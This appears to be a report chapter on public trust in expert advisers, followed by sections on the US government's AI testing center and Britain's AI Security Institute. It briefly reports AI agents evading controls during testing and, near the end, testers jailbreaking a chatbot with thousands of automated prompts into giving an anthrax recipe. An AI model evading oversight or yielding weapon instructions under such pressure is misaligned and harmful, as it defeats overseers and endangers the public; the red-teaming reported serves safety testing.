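Studies of governments can't easily separate an adviser's competence from perceived bias, because both are attached to the same person. Researchers can ask about each separately in surveys, and can sometimes change one without changing the other in experiments. These methods measure the public's views rather than leaders' views, but the public's views matter to leaders because a politician can dismiss experts at less political risk if voters already distrust them.

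### Trust in scientists across 68 countries

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, who all received the same questionnaire between November 2022 and August 2023. Respondents answered twelve questions about scientists on a scale from 1 (very low trust) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country had low trust overall.

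People were more confident in scientists' skill than in their motives. Average ratings were 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for concern about people's wellbeing and 3.33 for openness to other views. While 78 percent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57 percent thought most of them were honest. Most of the rest chose the middle of the scale rather than calling scientists dishonest. An advisory body that advertises its members' qualifications is mostly telling people something they already believe.

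Trust in scientists was lower among conservatives, people who favour hierarchies between social groups, and people with science-populist attitudes. Surprisingly, Cologna and colleagues found little or no credible evidence in most countries that graduates trusted scientists more than other people did.

Political orientation also mattered less than American debates might suggest. In most countries it had no clear link with trust, and in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa people on the right trusted scientists more. Cologna and colleagues suggest that the attitudes of party leaders may explain these patterns better than voters' own ideology. If they are right, a party leader who turns against an advisory body could lower trust in it among the party's supporters. However, the survey did not measure what leaders had said about scientists, so the role of party leaders is only a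 plausible explanation.

The survey took place online in every country but one, so it missed many people without internet access. Statistical checks also showed that people in different countries may have understood the questions slightly differently, which makes a ranking of countries unreliable.

Cologna and colleagues warn that even a small distrustful minority can affect policy if it includes people in power. For example, a single health secretary dismissed the US vaccine committee.

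### Measuring science-related populism

Researchers measure science-related populism with the SciPop scale, which has two statements for each of the four beliefs that define this kind of populism. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) lists all eight statements. The table gives one for each belief.

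| Belief | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people are virtuous | "Ordinary people are of good and honest character" |
| Academics are a corrupt elite | "Scientists are in cahoots with politicians and businesses" |
| The people should direct research | "Ordinary people should be involved in decisions about the topics scientists research" |
| The people should decide what is true | "Our society should rely more on common sense than on scientific studies" |

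Averaging the answers would be misleading, because a science-related populist must hold all four beliefs. Someone who scores 5 on three and 1 on the fourth would average 4, which looks strongly populist. Researchers can avoid this by using each person's lowest score of the four, which here is 1.

A person could agree with all eight statements and still think scientists are good at their work. Two of the statements rank scientific advice below experience or common sense, but the direct criticisms of scientists are about selfishness and collusion. The scale therefore measures something closer to perceived bias than to doubts about competence.

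Mede and colleagues surveyed 1,050 people in Switzerland by telephone in 2019 and found that only a minority held science-populist attitudes. These people tended to know less about science and have less personal contact with it than others, but they were more interested in it. Individual parts of this outlook are much more common. Mede and colleagues cite surveys in which 44 percent of Americans said experts deserve less trust than ordinary people, and 77 percent of Germans preferred people with practical experience to experts without it. A politician who attacks experts on one of these points can therefore appeal to many people who are not science populists.

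### American averages and the two parties

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026) reports that 77 percent of American adults have at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, down from 87 percent in April 2020. This ten-point fall over more than five years combines very different changes among Republicans and Democrats.

Among Republicans, confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has since stayed fairly steady. Democrats' views have hardly changed since before the pandemic, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026). If the parties are about the same size, a 22-point fall in one lowers the national average by only 11 points. Ninety percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans now express confidence, for an average of 77.5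 percent on the same assumption.

A Republican president depends mostly on Republican voters, so national average confidence in scientists is a poor guide to how much support he would lose by dismissing one. But about two-thirds of Republicans still have some confidence in scientists, so a president who attacked scientists as a whole would be at odds with most of his own party.

Among Democrats, 56 percent of college graduates have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37 percent of those without a degree. Few Republicans have that much confidence, with or without a degree. Americans' confidence in all eight groups that Pew Research Center asked about, including the military and business leaders, fell between 2020 and 2023, so part of the decline in confidence in scientists was not specific to them.

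The party gap in trust in science is also fairly new. *The anti-science era*, a blog post by Bondegezou (2026), describes research by Jonathan Schulman and colleagues, who found that 50 years ago Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did. Conservatism alone therefore cannot explain the present gap.

### Health officials and the doctors who disagree with them

The dispute over American vaccine policy allows a comparison of public trust in officials and in the experts who oppose them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults about whom they trusted for public health information.

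| Person or group | Share of adults who were confident |
|---|---|
| American Academy of Pediatrics | 77% |
| Career scientists at federal health agencies | 67% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 60% |
| Anthony Fauci, when he was in office | 54% |
| Leaders of federal health agencies | 43% |
| Mehmet Oz, head of Medicare and Medicaid | 42% |
| Robert F. Kennedy Jr., health secretary | 38% |

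People trusted Oz, a heart surgeon, only slightly more than they trusted Kennedy, a lawyer, and the difference could be due to chance. Oz's medical career seems to have earned him little extra trust, although the two men differ in many other ways. Fauci also had a long scientific career, but people trusted him less than they trusted unnamed career scientists. Political attacks on him during the pandemic may explain the difference.

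In the survey, 42 percent of Americans said they would accept the academy's advice if it and the CDC disagreed about hepatitis B vaccination for newborns, and 11 percent said they would accept the CDC's. About half did not choose either side, with 32 percent unsure and 16 percent saying they would accept neither.

Confidence in the CDC fell from 76 percent in February 2024 to 67 percent in February 2025, the month Kennedy took office. He did not dismiss the vaccine committee until June, so at least part of the decline came before his main changes to vaccine policy, perhaps because people were reacting to the new administration rather than to the CDC's scientific work. By August 2026, confidence in the CDC and two other health agencies was between 59 and 61 percent, while 87 percent of people trusted their own doctor or nurse, according to Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians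 and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026). Mogensen (2026), in *Americans’ trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds*, reports that only 12 percent trust the CDC's recommendations a great deal.

Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a British poll of 4,262 adults, commissioned by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science, that examined the reasons for trust more directly. Trust depended less on judgments of scientists' expertise than on whether respondents felt scientists were on the side of people like them. Sixty-three percent gave scientists in general at least seven out of ten for trust, but only 42 percent had high trust in scientists who work for the government. Scientists may therefore lose some trust when they join a government body, even though their expertise has not changed.

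Surveys like this cannot show what causes what. People may distrust scientists because they think scientists are on the other side, or they may reject a scientific conclusion first and look for a reason afterwards. Experiments can partly solve this problem.

### An experiment with populists and expert advice

*Do Populists Listen to Expertise?* (Peresman, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) tested how more than 7,500 people in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic responded to expert advice. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a pattern found afterwards as one they had expected.

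Each person read four short invented scenarios. Two were about medical decisions: where to give birth, and how to treat a child who identifies as transgender. The other two were about climate and immigration policy.

In the vignette about childbirth, an expert authority advised having the baby either at home or in hospital. The stronger version of the advice gave reasons and cited research. The weaker version cited no evidence and gave only a poor reason, such as that this is what people usually do. Some respondents then read that a government source supported the advice, others read that an independent source such as academic researchers supported it, and the rest read nothing more. These combinations made twelve versions, and each respondent read one chosen at random. Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to follow the advice. They also rated how well reasoned and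 how politically biased it was.

Peresman and colleagues measured political populism rather than science-related populism. Their scale covers faith in the people, hostility to elites, and a belief that politics is a struggle between good and evil. They scored each part from 0 to 1 and multiplied the three scores, so only people who scored high on all three counted as very populist. Someone who scores 0.8 on every part gets 0.51 overall, which would fall to 0.06 if one of those scores were 0.1.

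| Change | Effect on willingness to accept the advice (five-point scale) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| From the lowest to the highest possible populism score | −0.44 | Yes |
| A stronger argument instead of a weaker one | +0.22 | Yes |
| Any additional expert source | +0.02 | No |
| An additional government source | −0.01 | No |
| An additional independent source | +0.05 | Yes |

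More populist people were less willing to accept advice, but a better argument increased their willingness about as much as anyone else's, so the gap remained. The increase was as large as the difference in willingness between two people half the populism scale apart. The stronger arguments had this effect even though respondents rated their reasoning only 3.37 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.99 for the weaker ones.

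All the advice in the experiment already came from an expert authority, and the source was an extra one. The results show that a second, unnamed expert adds almost nothing to the first, but the experiment did not test whether expert authority itself has an effect. Peresman and colleagues doubt that people ignore sources, and think the way they presented the source may have been too weak to matter. The small benefit of an independent source appeared only in the climate and immigration vignettes. These were also the only ones that used the word "independent", so either the word or the political subject could explain the benefit.

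### Why populists accepted less advice

Populists thought the same advice was more biased and less well reasoned than other people did. Respondents with the highest populism score rated its political bias 0.95 points higher on a five-point scale than those with the lowest score, and rated its reasoning 0.40 points lower.

Peresman and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through a third factor. They estimated how strongly populism predicted perceived bias, and how strongly perceived bias predicted rejection of the advice among equally populist people. Together, these two links accounted for about 97 percent of the gap, or roughly 0.43 of the 0.44 points. Populism had no clear effect of its own once they adjusted for perceived bias.

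A separate analysis found that judgments of poor reasoning accounted for about 77 percent. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because people who think advice is biased usually also think it is badly argued.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the effects of arguments and sources, because perceptions of bias were not randomly assigned. Someone who disliked the advice for another reason might have called it biased to justify rejecting it. Peresman and colleagues controlled for people's earlier opinions on each subject, and the link between populism and perceived bias remained. But a general habit of suspicion could still explain why the same people reject advice, doubt its reasoning and see bias in it.

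The study has other limits. The main results exclude the 29 percent of respondents who could not identify the vignettes' topics afterwards, although including them changed the results little. The sample leaned left and underrepresented people with the least education. The results also varied by country, with populism predicting less acceptance on three of the four subjects in the Netherlands and on none in Britain.

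The survey in Peresman and colleagues' study suggests that populists do not oppose expertise as such. Among the most populist quarter of the sample, 62 percent trusted scientists and only 8 percent trusted their national government. Among the least populist quarter, the figures were 87 percent and 47 percent. An adviser who seems close to the government may therefore lose the trust of more populists than one who merely seems academic.

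Only 8 percent of the populists thought it acceptable for politicians to support policies that contradict what experts say, a slightly smaller share than among the least populist respondents. A leader who overrules experts may therefore need to persuade populist voters that those experts are corrupt, as Kennedy said of the vaccine committee, or are not real experts.

### When experts agree

People may find it easier to believe that a single expert is biased than that a whole field is, so telling them that nearly all experts agree might overcome their suspicion. Eric Merkley (2020) tested this in *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus*, using a survey of 3,600 Americans and an older national survey. People with more anti-intellectualism, which Merkley defines as a general mistrust of experts and intellectuals, were more likely to reject scientists' positions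 on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation.

In an experiment within the survey, Merkley told some respondents that experts agreed on these subjects. The most anti-intellectual respondents became more opposed to the experts' position. In another part of the study, mistrust of experts had more influence on how people responded to the consensus if they had first read populist rhetoric, even when the rhetoric did not mention experts. A politician who attacks bankers or party elites might therefore reduce scientific advisers' influence without mentioning them.

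Peresman and colleagues cite two contrary findings. In a 2022 study by Bergan, Lapinski and Turner, expert consensus on protecting water under the US Clean Water Act persuaded even populists who strongly distrusted experts. The political scientist Alexander Coppock found that arguments and evidence move people across the political spectrum by similar amounts. The results may differ because people had firmer views on nuclear power than on a water law. Merkley also recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and they may not be typical of Americans. It seems safer to conclude that consensus sometimes fails to persuade the most distrustful people than that it usually backfires.

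### Experts who take political sides

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Floyd Jiuyun Zhang, 2023) studied the endorsement's effect on more than 4,000 Americans. Some read about the endorsement, while others read about a new design for the journal.

*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and also lowered their trust in scientists in general. When Zhang offered them articles about Covid, those who had read about the endorsement were much less likely to ask for ones from *Nature*, so they may have missed information they needed. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and Zhang found no evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate. The journal's editors responded in 2023 that they would still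 endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it.

Supporting a policy seems to damage credibility less than supporting a candidate. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans posts by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he supported limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. The particular policy may therefore matter more than the act of recommending one.

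In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found a more consistent penalty when they asked about 4,000 Americans to rate invented academics with different political leanings. Respondents found politically neutral academics the most credible. Stronger political statements reduced credibility more, especially among respondents on the other side. These academics revealed a political identity, whereas Kotcher's scientist recommended policies in his own field. An adviser may be able to argue for a policy such as a flood defence without losing much credibility, but lose far more by praising the party that promised it.

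Survey answers are also inconsistent on whether scientists should recommend policies. In the 68-country survey, only 23 percent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. In the five-country study, only 22 percent of the most populist people and 33 percent of the least populist thought public advocacy by scientists was acceptable. The surveys used different wording and covered different countries, so an adviser should not rely much on either result.

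Peresman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Petersen and others, in which open discussion of the drawbacks of Covid vaccines made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. A government that wants to raise vaccination rates quickly and an agency that wants to keep the public's trust in the long term could therefore disagree about how frank to be.

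### Does bias defeat competence?

Zhang's experiment is the closest of these studies to a direct test of Crawford and Sobel's theory that perceived bias can make expertise worthless to a listener. *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden revealed something about its editors' aims without changing how well they choose scientific papers. Trump supporters who learned of it wanted less of the journal's information, as the theory predicts. But they may also have decided that the editors were less competent, so the experiment does not completely separate perceived bias from perceived incompetence. The theory also does not obviously explain why Biden supporters who learned of the endorsement hardly trusted the journal more, unless they had already assumed that it shared their preference.

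The five-country study supports a weaker version of the theory. Perceived bias was closely linked to rejection, but people who perceived bias still responded to good arguments. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a strongly biased expert cannot make a message more believable by wording it better. Reasons and evidence may help because they let listeners judge the advice for themselves. However, respondents could not look up the research in the vignettes, so the prospect of checking it may have been enough.

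There is less support for the idea, drawn from Di Tella and Rotemberg, that expertise itself alarms people who fear betrayal. An extra expert seemed to help slightly less with more populist respondents, but the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence. Merkley's most anti-intellectual respondents fit the idea better, since they moved away from the experts' view when they learned how many experts agreed.

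These results suggest that an advisory body seeking public support would probably gain more by explaining its reasons than by adding another professor. It should also avoid any sign of party loyalty.

### Why leaders may react differently

Experiments that ask people whether they would follow advice cannot represent a leader who finds the advice convincing but inconvenient. People who read a vignette lose nothing by accepting its advice, while a president who accepts similar advice may have to give up a project he has promised to voters. He may also believe the adviser completely and go ahead anyway, as Nixon did with the Safeguard missile defence system.

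A persuasive adviser may be more dangerous to such a leader than a weak one, as Richard Garwin was to Nixon in the dispute over the supersonic airliner. If good arguments work on populists and non-populists alike, an adviser who makes them in public could win over some of the leader's supporters.

The vignettes in the five-country study also left out leaders' attacks on experts, such as a president's claim that the expert is corrupt. Peresman and colleagues call for research on how such attacks affect populist voters. Outside an experiment, many people hear the attack before the advice, or never hear the advice.

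Public trust can protect advisers only if voters notice a dismissal and care enough to punish the politician responsible. People who tell pollsters they trust scientists may still vote on prices or immigration. Kennedy was still health secretary in February 2026, although twice as many Americans trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics on public health as trusted him.

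## What has happened to the US government's AI safety testers

The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, is a small office in the Commerce Department that most voters have probably never heard of. Its staff still test models, but between April and November 2026 it lost two directors, the White House stopped most of its public test reports, and some of its officials began reporting informally to the White House.

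### What the center does

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, often before companies release them. It mainly checks whether a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological or chemical weapon. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also lists two other duties: looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Opposing regulation is an odd job for a laboratory because it requires the staff to take a political side.

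In July 2026 the center and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and the testers had built in a way through. Officials can use such a test to learn how capable a model is, but they still have to judge whether the danger justifies restricting it.

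Developers give the center access under voluntary agreements, and no law requires anyone to act on its results. Congress provides about $10 million a year. A federal loan added roughly $5 million in 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Britain's institute receives several times as much.

CAISI's technical reputation comes more from its staff than from its public record. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In July they included Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models listed several flaws that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have found flaws that nobody made public.

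### Two directors in four months

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main duties had hardly changed. But its priorities did shift. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first, and also included competition with China.

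In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, but the White House made him resign after four days. It did so once it realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to loosen its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

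Burns had barely had time to give advice that the White House could dislike, so it must have judged his aims by his former employer, which makes this an unusually clear case of perceived bias. A critic could also reasonably object that he would oversee tests of models made by a company he had recently worked for, and of its competitors' models. But few people who can test frontier models have never worked for a company that makes them. Christiano kept his post despite having worked for OpenAI, although a director has more control over what the center reports.

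Chris Fall took over about a week later. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so the White House had replaced one technically qualified director with another. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent successor within weeks, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports. In November, NIST head Arvind Raman was still running the center on an acting basis.

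The center changed its name again that autumn, to CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order applied across the executive branch, so the new name is little evidence of how officials regarded the center.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026 administration officials, including the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, adds that in May the White House had already made the center take down an announcement of agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The center continued testing models and sharing results inside the government.

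The center still published some assessments. On July 17 it released one of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. An assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed on July 23. Both assessments found the models behind the American frontier, which suited an administration that wanted to show that America was ahead.

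The center also still publishes general guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, for companies whose AI agents evade controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In early December NIST was inviting comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* is therefore too broad in saying that the center has stopped publishing its research. But NIST's list of recent AI work included no assessment of a particular model since the one of Kimi K3.

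A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, which is a reasonable argument for secrecy. However, the Kimi K3 assessment gave scores and limitations without explaining how to carry out an attack, and the center could presumably report on American models in the same way. Without such reports, outsiders must rely mostly on what developers and the testers they choose disclose. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

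### The restrictions on Anthropic

The center had an unusually good opportunity to influence a decision that same summer. Straight Arrow News reports that the Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic in June to stop foreign users from reaching its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's models were unavailable for nearly three weeks. Lutnick then lifted the restrictions and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

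The center appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

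This account is plausible but hard to confirm. The test results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the restrictions, contradicted them or were irrelevant. Fall's technical meetings may also have shaped the changes that satisfied Lutnick. And testing what a model can do would not have settled every question. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* points to a concern about who was using the models, which is more a matter for investigators than for a laboratory.

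Still, the center's results were probably not decisive, since its director was not in the first discussions. The center had the relevant expertise and had tested the model in time, and its own department issued the order. But unlike the Congressional Budget Office, it had no settled role in the procedure, so nobody had to consult it.

### Why the companies wanted to keep it

OpenAI told administration officials that the center was important and that they should preserve its power, even though a developer might be expected to welcome a weaker tester. In June the company also published a policy proposal calling for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the center could do sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies.

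OpenAI also had a commercial reason to favor the center. The center cannot block a release, and its agreements are voluntary. If security agencies took over testing, they might judge a model dangerous and delay it, and they would be less likely to share their findings. A company that expects some government testing would sensibly prefer a civilian laboratory it already knows.

Under Carpenter's theory of reputation, OpenAI would be a valuable ally, since the administration wants American AI companies to succeed. But OpenAI's support did not prevent the halt to publication. It also exposes the center to the charge Kennedy made against the vaccine committee, that it serves the industry it assesses. The Associated Press reports that some critics already fear officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please technology companies.

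### Why the government sidelined its own testers

Hostility to experts fits these events poorly, although it is the explanation that most resembles populism. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But the reported complaints about the center were not about its staff's competence, and nobody proposed that ordinary people should judge which models are dangerous. Fall and Raman both had strong scientific credentials. No statute protects the center, so an administration that wanted to remove technical experts could have closed it with little trouble.

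The quarrel with Anthropic explains Burns's removal well, but it doesn't explain why officials took down an announcement about three of Anthropic's competitors or stopped publication in general. There is also no public evidence that it caused Fall's resignation.

Dislike of regulation explains more of the background. It fits Lutnick's language in 2025, the voluntary agreements and perhaps the small budget. Sacks warned in 2026 that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it. But an administration guided only by this worry would not have restricted Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks, a far heavier intervention than publishing a test score. Lutnick's own department cited national security to justify restricting a company's products, a year after he had accused others of using national security as a pretext for regulation.

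Competition from security officials is the main reason the center has lost influence. In April Anthropic restricted access to a version of Mythos because of its hacking ability, so AI testing began to matter to people responsible for cyber defence. Cairncross and Bessent wanted security to play a larger part in evaluating models, and the June executive order was a victory for them. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A national security memo from the same week discussed threats from AI but left out the center. In July the White House also left it out of Gold Eagle, a programme for sharing reports of software flaws, although the Commerce Department took part.

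This resembles the decline of Nixon's science committee, PSAC, whose defence work moved to the National Security Council's staff. The comparison has limits because PSAC's members, unlike CAISI's staff, had opposed the president in front of Congress. The National Security Agency also worked with the center on the October guidance, so the security agencies did not shut it out entirely. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, in about April to help manage the center.

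These officials can't be sorted neatly by whether they feared AI. Bessent wanted more attention to security in testing, but in October he called it alarmist when leading AI figures warned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Most of what is known about their disputes comes from anonymous officials, who may have wanted to make a rival look bad. There is better evidence that security officials gained control than about why they wanted it.

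### Moving closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to a White House official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

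Some people think this could bring the center prominence and money. The restrictions on Anthropic are a reason to take the argument seriously, because the center did its tests but its director wasn't in the first discussions. An official who works near Cairncross can tell him, before he announces a restriction, that it rests on a misunderstanding. PSAC had its greatest influence after Eisenhower moved it into the White House.

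PSAC also shows the danger, because it became dispensable once the White House could get similar advice elsewhere. If that happened to the center, it would have few ways to tell anyone else what it found, and FACA's openness rules do not cover its staff, who are government employees. Congress, not the White House, sets the center's main budget, which was still $10 million in November.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, fears that treating model safety as a national security matter will justify secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. For example, a test for hacking ability would not reveal whether a model gives worse answers to some groups of customers. The government testing center's main tests left out many such harms before the move, but closer ties to security officials make the center less likely to add them.

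### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a new body for AI policy above the center, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads this group of senior officials. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the other leaders as the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. Other members include the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries, while Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. Press reports name no members from the testing center.

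The Force coordinates policy and does not test models. It has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027, though the White House may count from the day it formally set up the group. The Force's charter also covers whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government, according to Hindustan Times. At its first meeting, the group discussed no new laws, but it planned a system for companies to report breaches.

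The Force commissioned a separate report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says the council is to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", among other concerns. As of early December 2026 there was no public sign that the report had appeared. Sacks, who now serves on the council, has already warned against heavy testing. If the council publishes a report, Trump will have to tell Congress how he plans to respond, but he will not have to follow it.

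The administration is relying on companies to arrange much of their own oversight. In late September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". They promised internal evaluations, audits by outside firms and reviews by their boards. CBS News's description of the accord mentions no government test. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December 4, the companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is to meet by January 31, 2027, to judge whether they are keeping their promises.

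Outside auditors could make the center easier to replace. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a group that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that the purpose of government testing was now unclear. One possible purpose is to provide more independent testing, since companies can limit what their auditors see or stop using them. But the center also needs the companies' consent, so at present it has much the same weakness.

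### What Congress could put into law

Congress has never written the center's duties into law, so Lutnick could rename it and change its priorities without asking Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Super Intelligence Force on similar grounds, saying it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted the Great American AI Act, which would strengthen the center. The House science committee considered a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026. The table shows both proposals as they stood in July.

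| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Considered and amended in committee | A draft, not yet introduced |
| Funding for the center | Up to $20 million | Up to $100 million |
| Where it would sit | In NIST, with a study of whether to move it | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Main change | Writes its existing work into law | Lets it license and oversee private auditors |

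The narrower bill would probably make the center harder to abolish, since Lewis found that agencies created by statute tend to last longer. But closure has not been the center's main problem. Judging by Transformer's description, the bill would make the center's present work more stable, but would not require the White House to wait for its tests or publish the results. Lawmakers wanted to offer more than $20 million, but a House rule stopped them.

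The Great American AI Act would do more for the center's influence. Frontier developers would have to use an auditor licensed by the center, giving it a regular task that companies depended on. Developers could still ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft met opposition because it would also have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

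Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding reasons to delay a product. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and experience with secret research. Moving there might give the center better equipment, but it could also make the center less likely to publish its work.

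Even the $100 million would be a ceiling, because Congress sets the center's funding each year and could stop it, as it did for the Office of Technology Assessment. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed by then will lapse.

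## AI safety advisers in Britain, California and the United Nations

Britain's AI Security Institute has no more power to block a new AI model than the US testing center, but it has kept its funding, access to ministers and freedom to publish. Other AI safety advisers, who serve California's governor or answer to no single government, face different dangers.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government that followed kept it. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and crime rather than bias or free speech. This probably made it harder to accuse the institute of censorship, a complaint Howard Lutnick made when he renamed the American institute four months later.

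*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the developers, who try to fix them.

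Published comparisons of the British and American budgets differ because they count different things. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million ($88 million), almost nine times the $10 million that the American center gets from Congress. Transformer says the institute has almost six times the center's funding, which is consistent with counting another $5 million a year from a federal loan in the center's total. The Indian Express reports £360 million, but this is the total government backing rather than a yearly budget. The institute has about 100 employees, more than three times as many as the center.

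In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, had asked for an increase, according to its *Budget Bytes*. The institute, like the American center, therefore has support from the industry whose products it tests.

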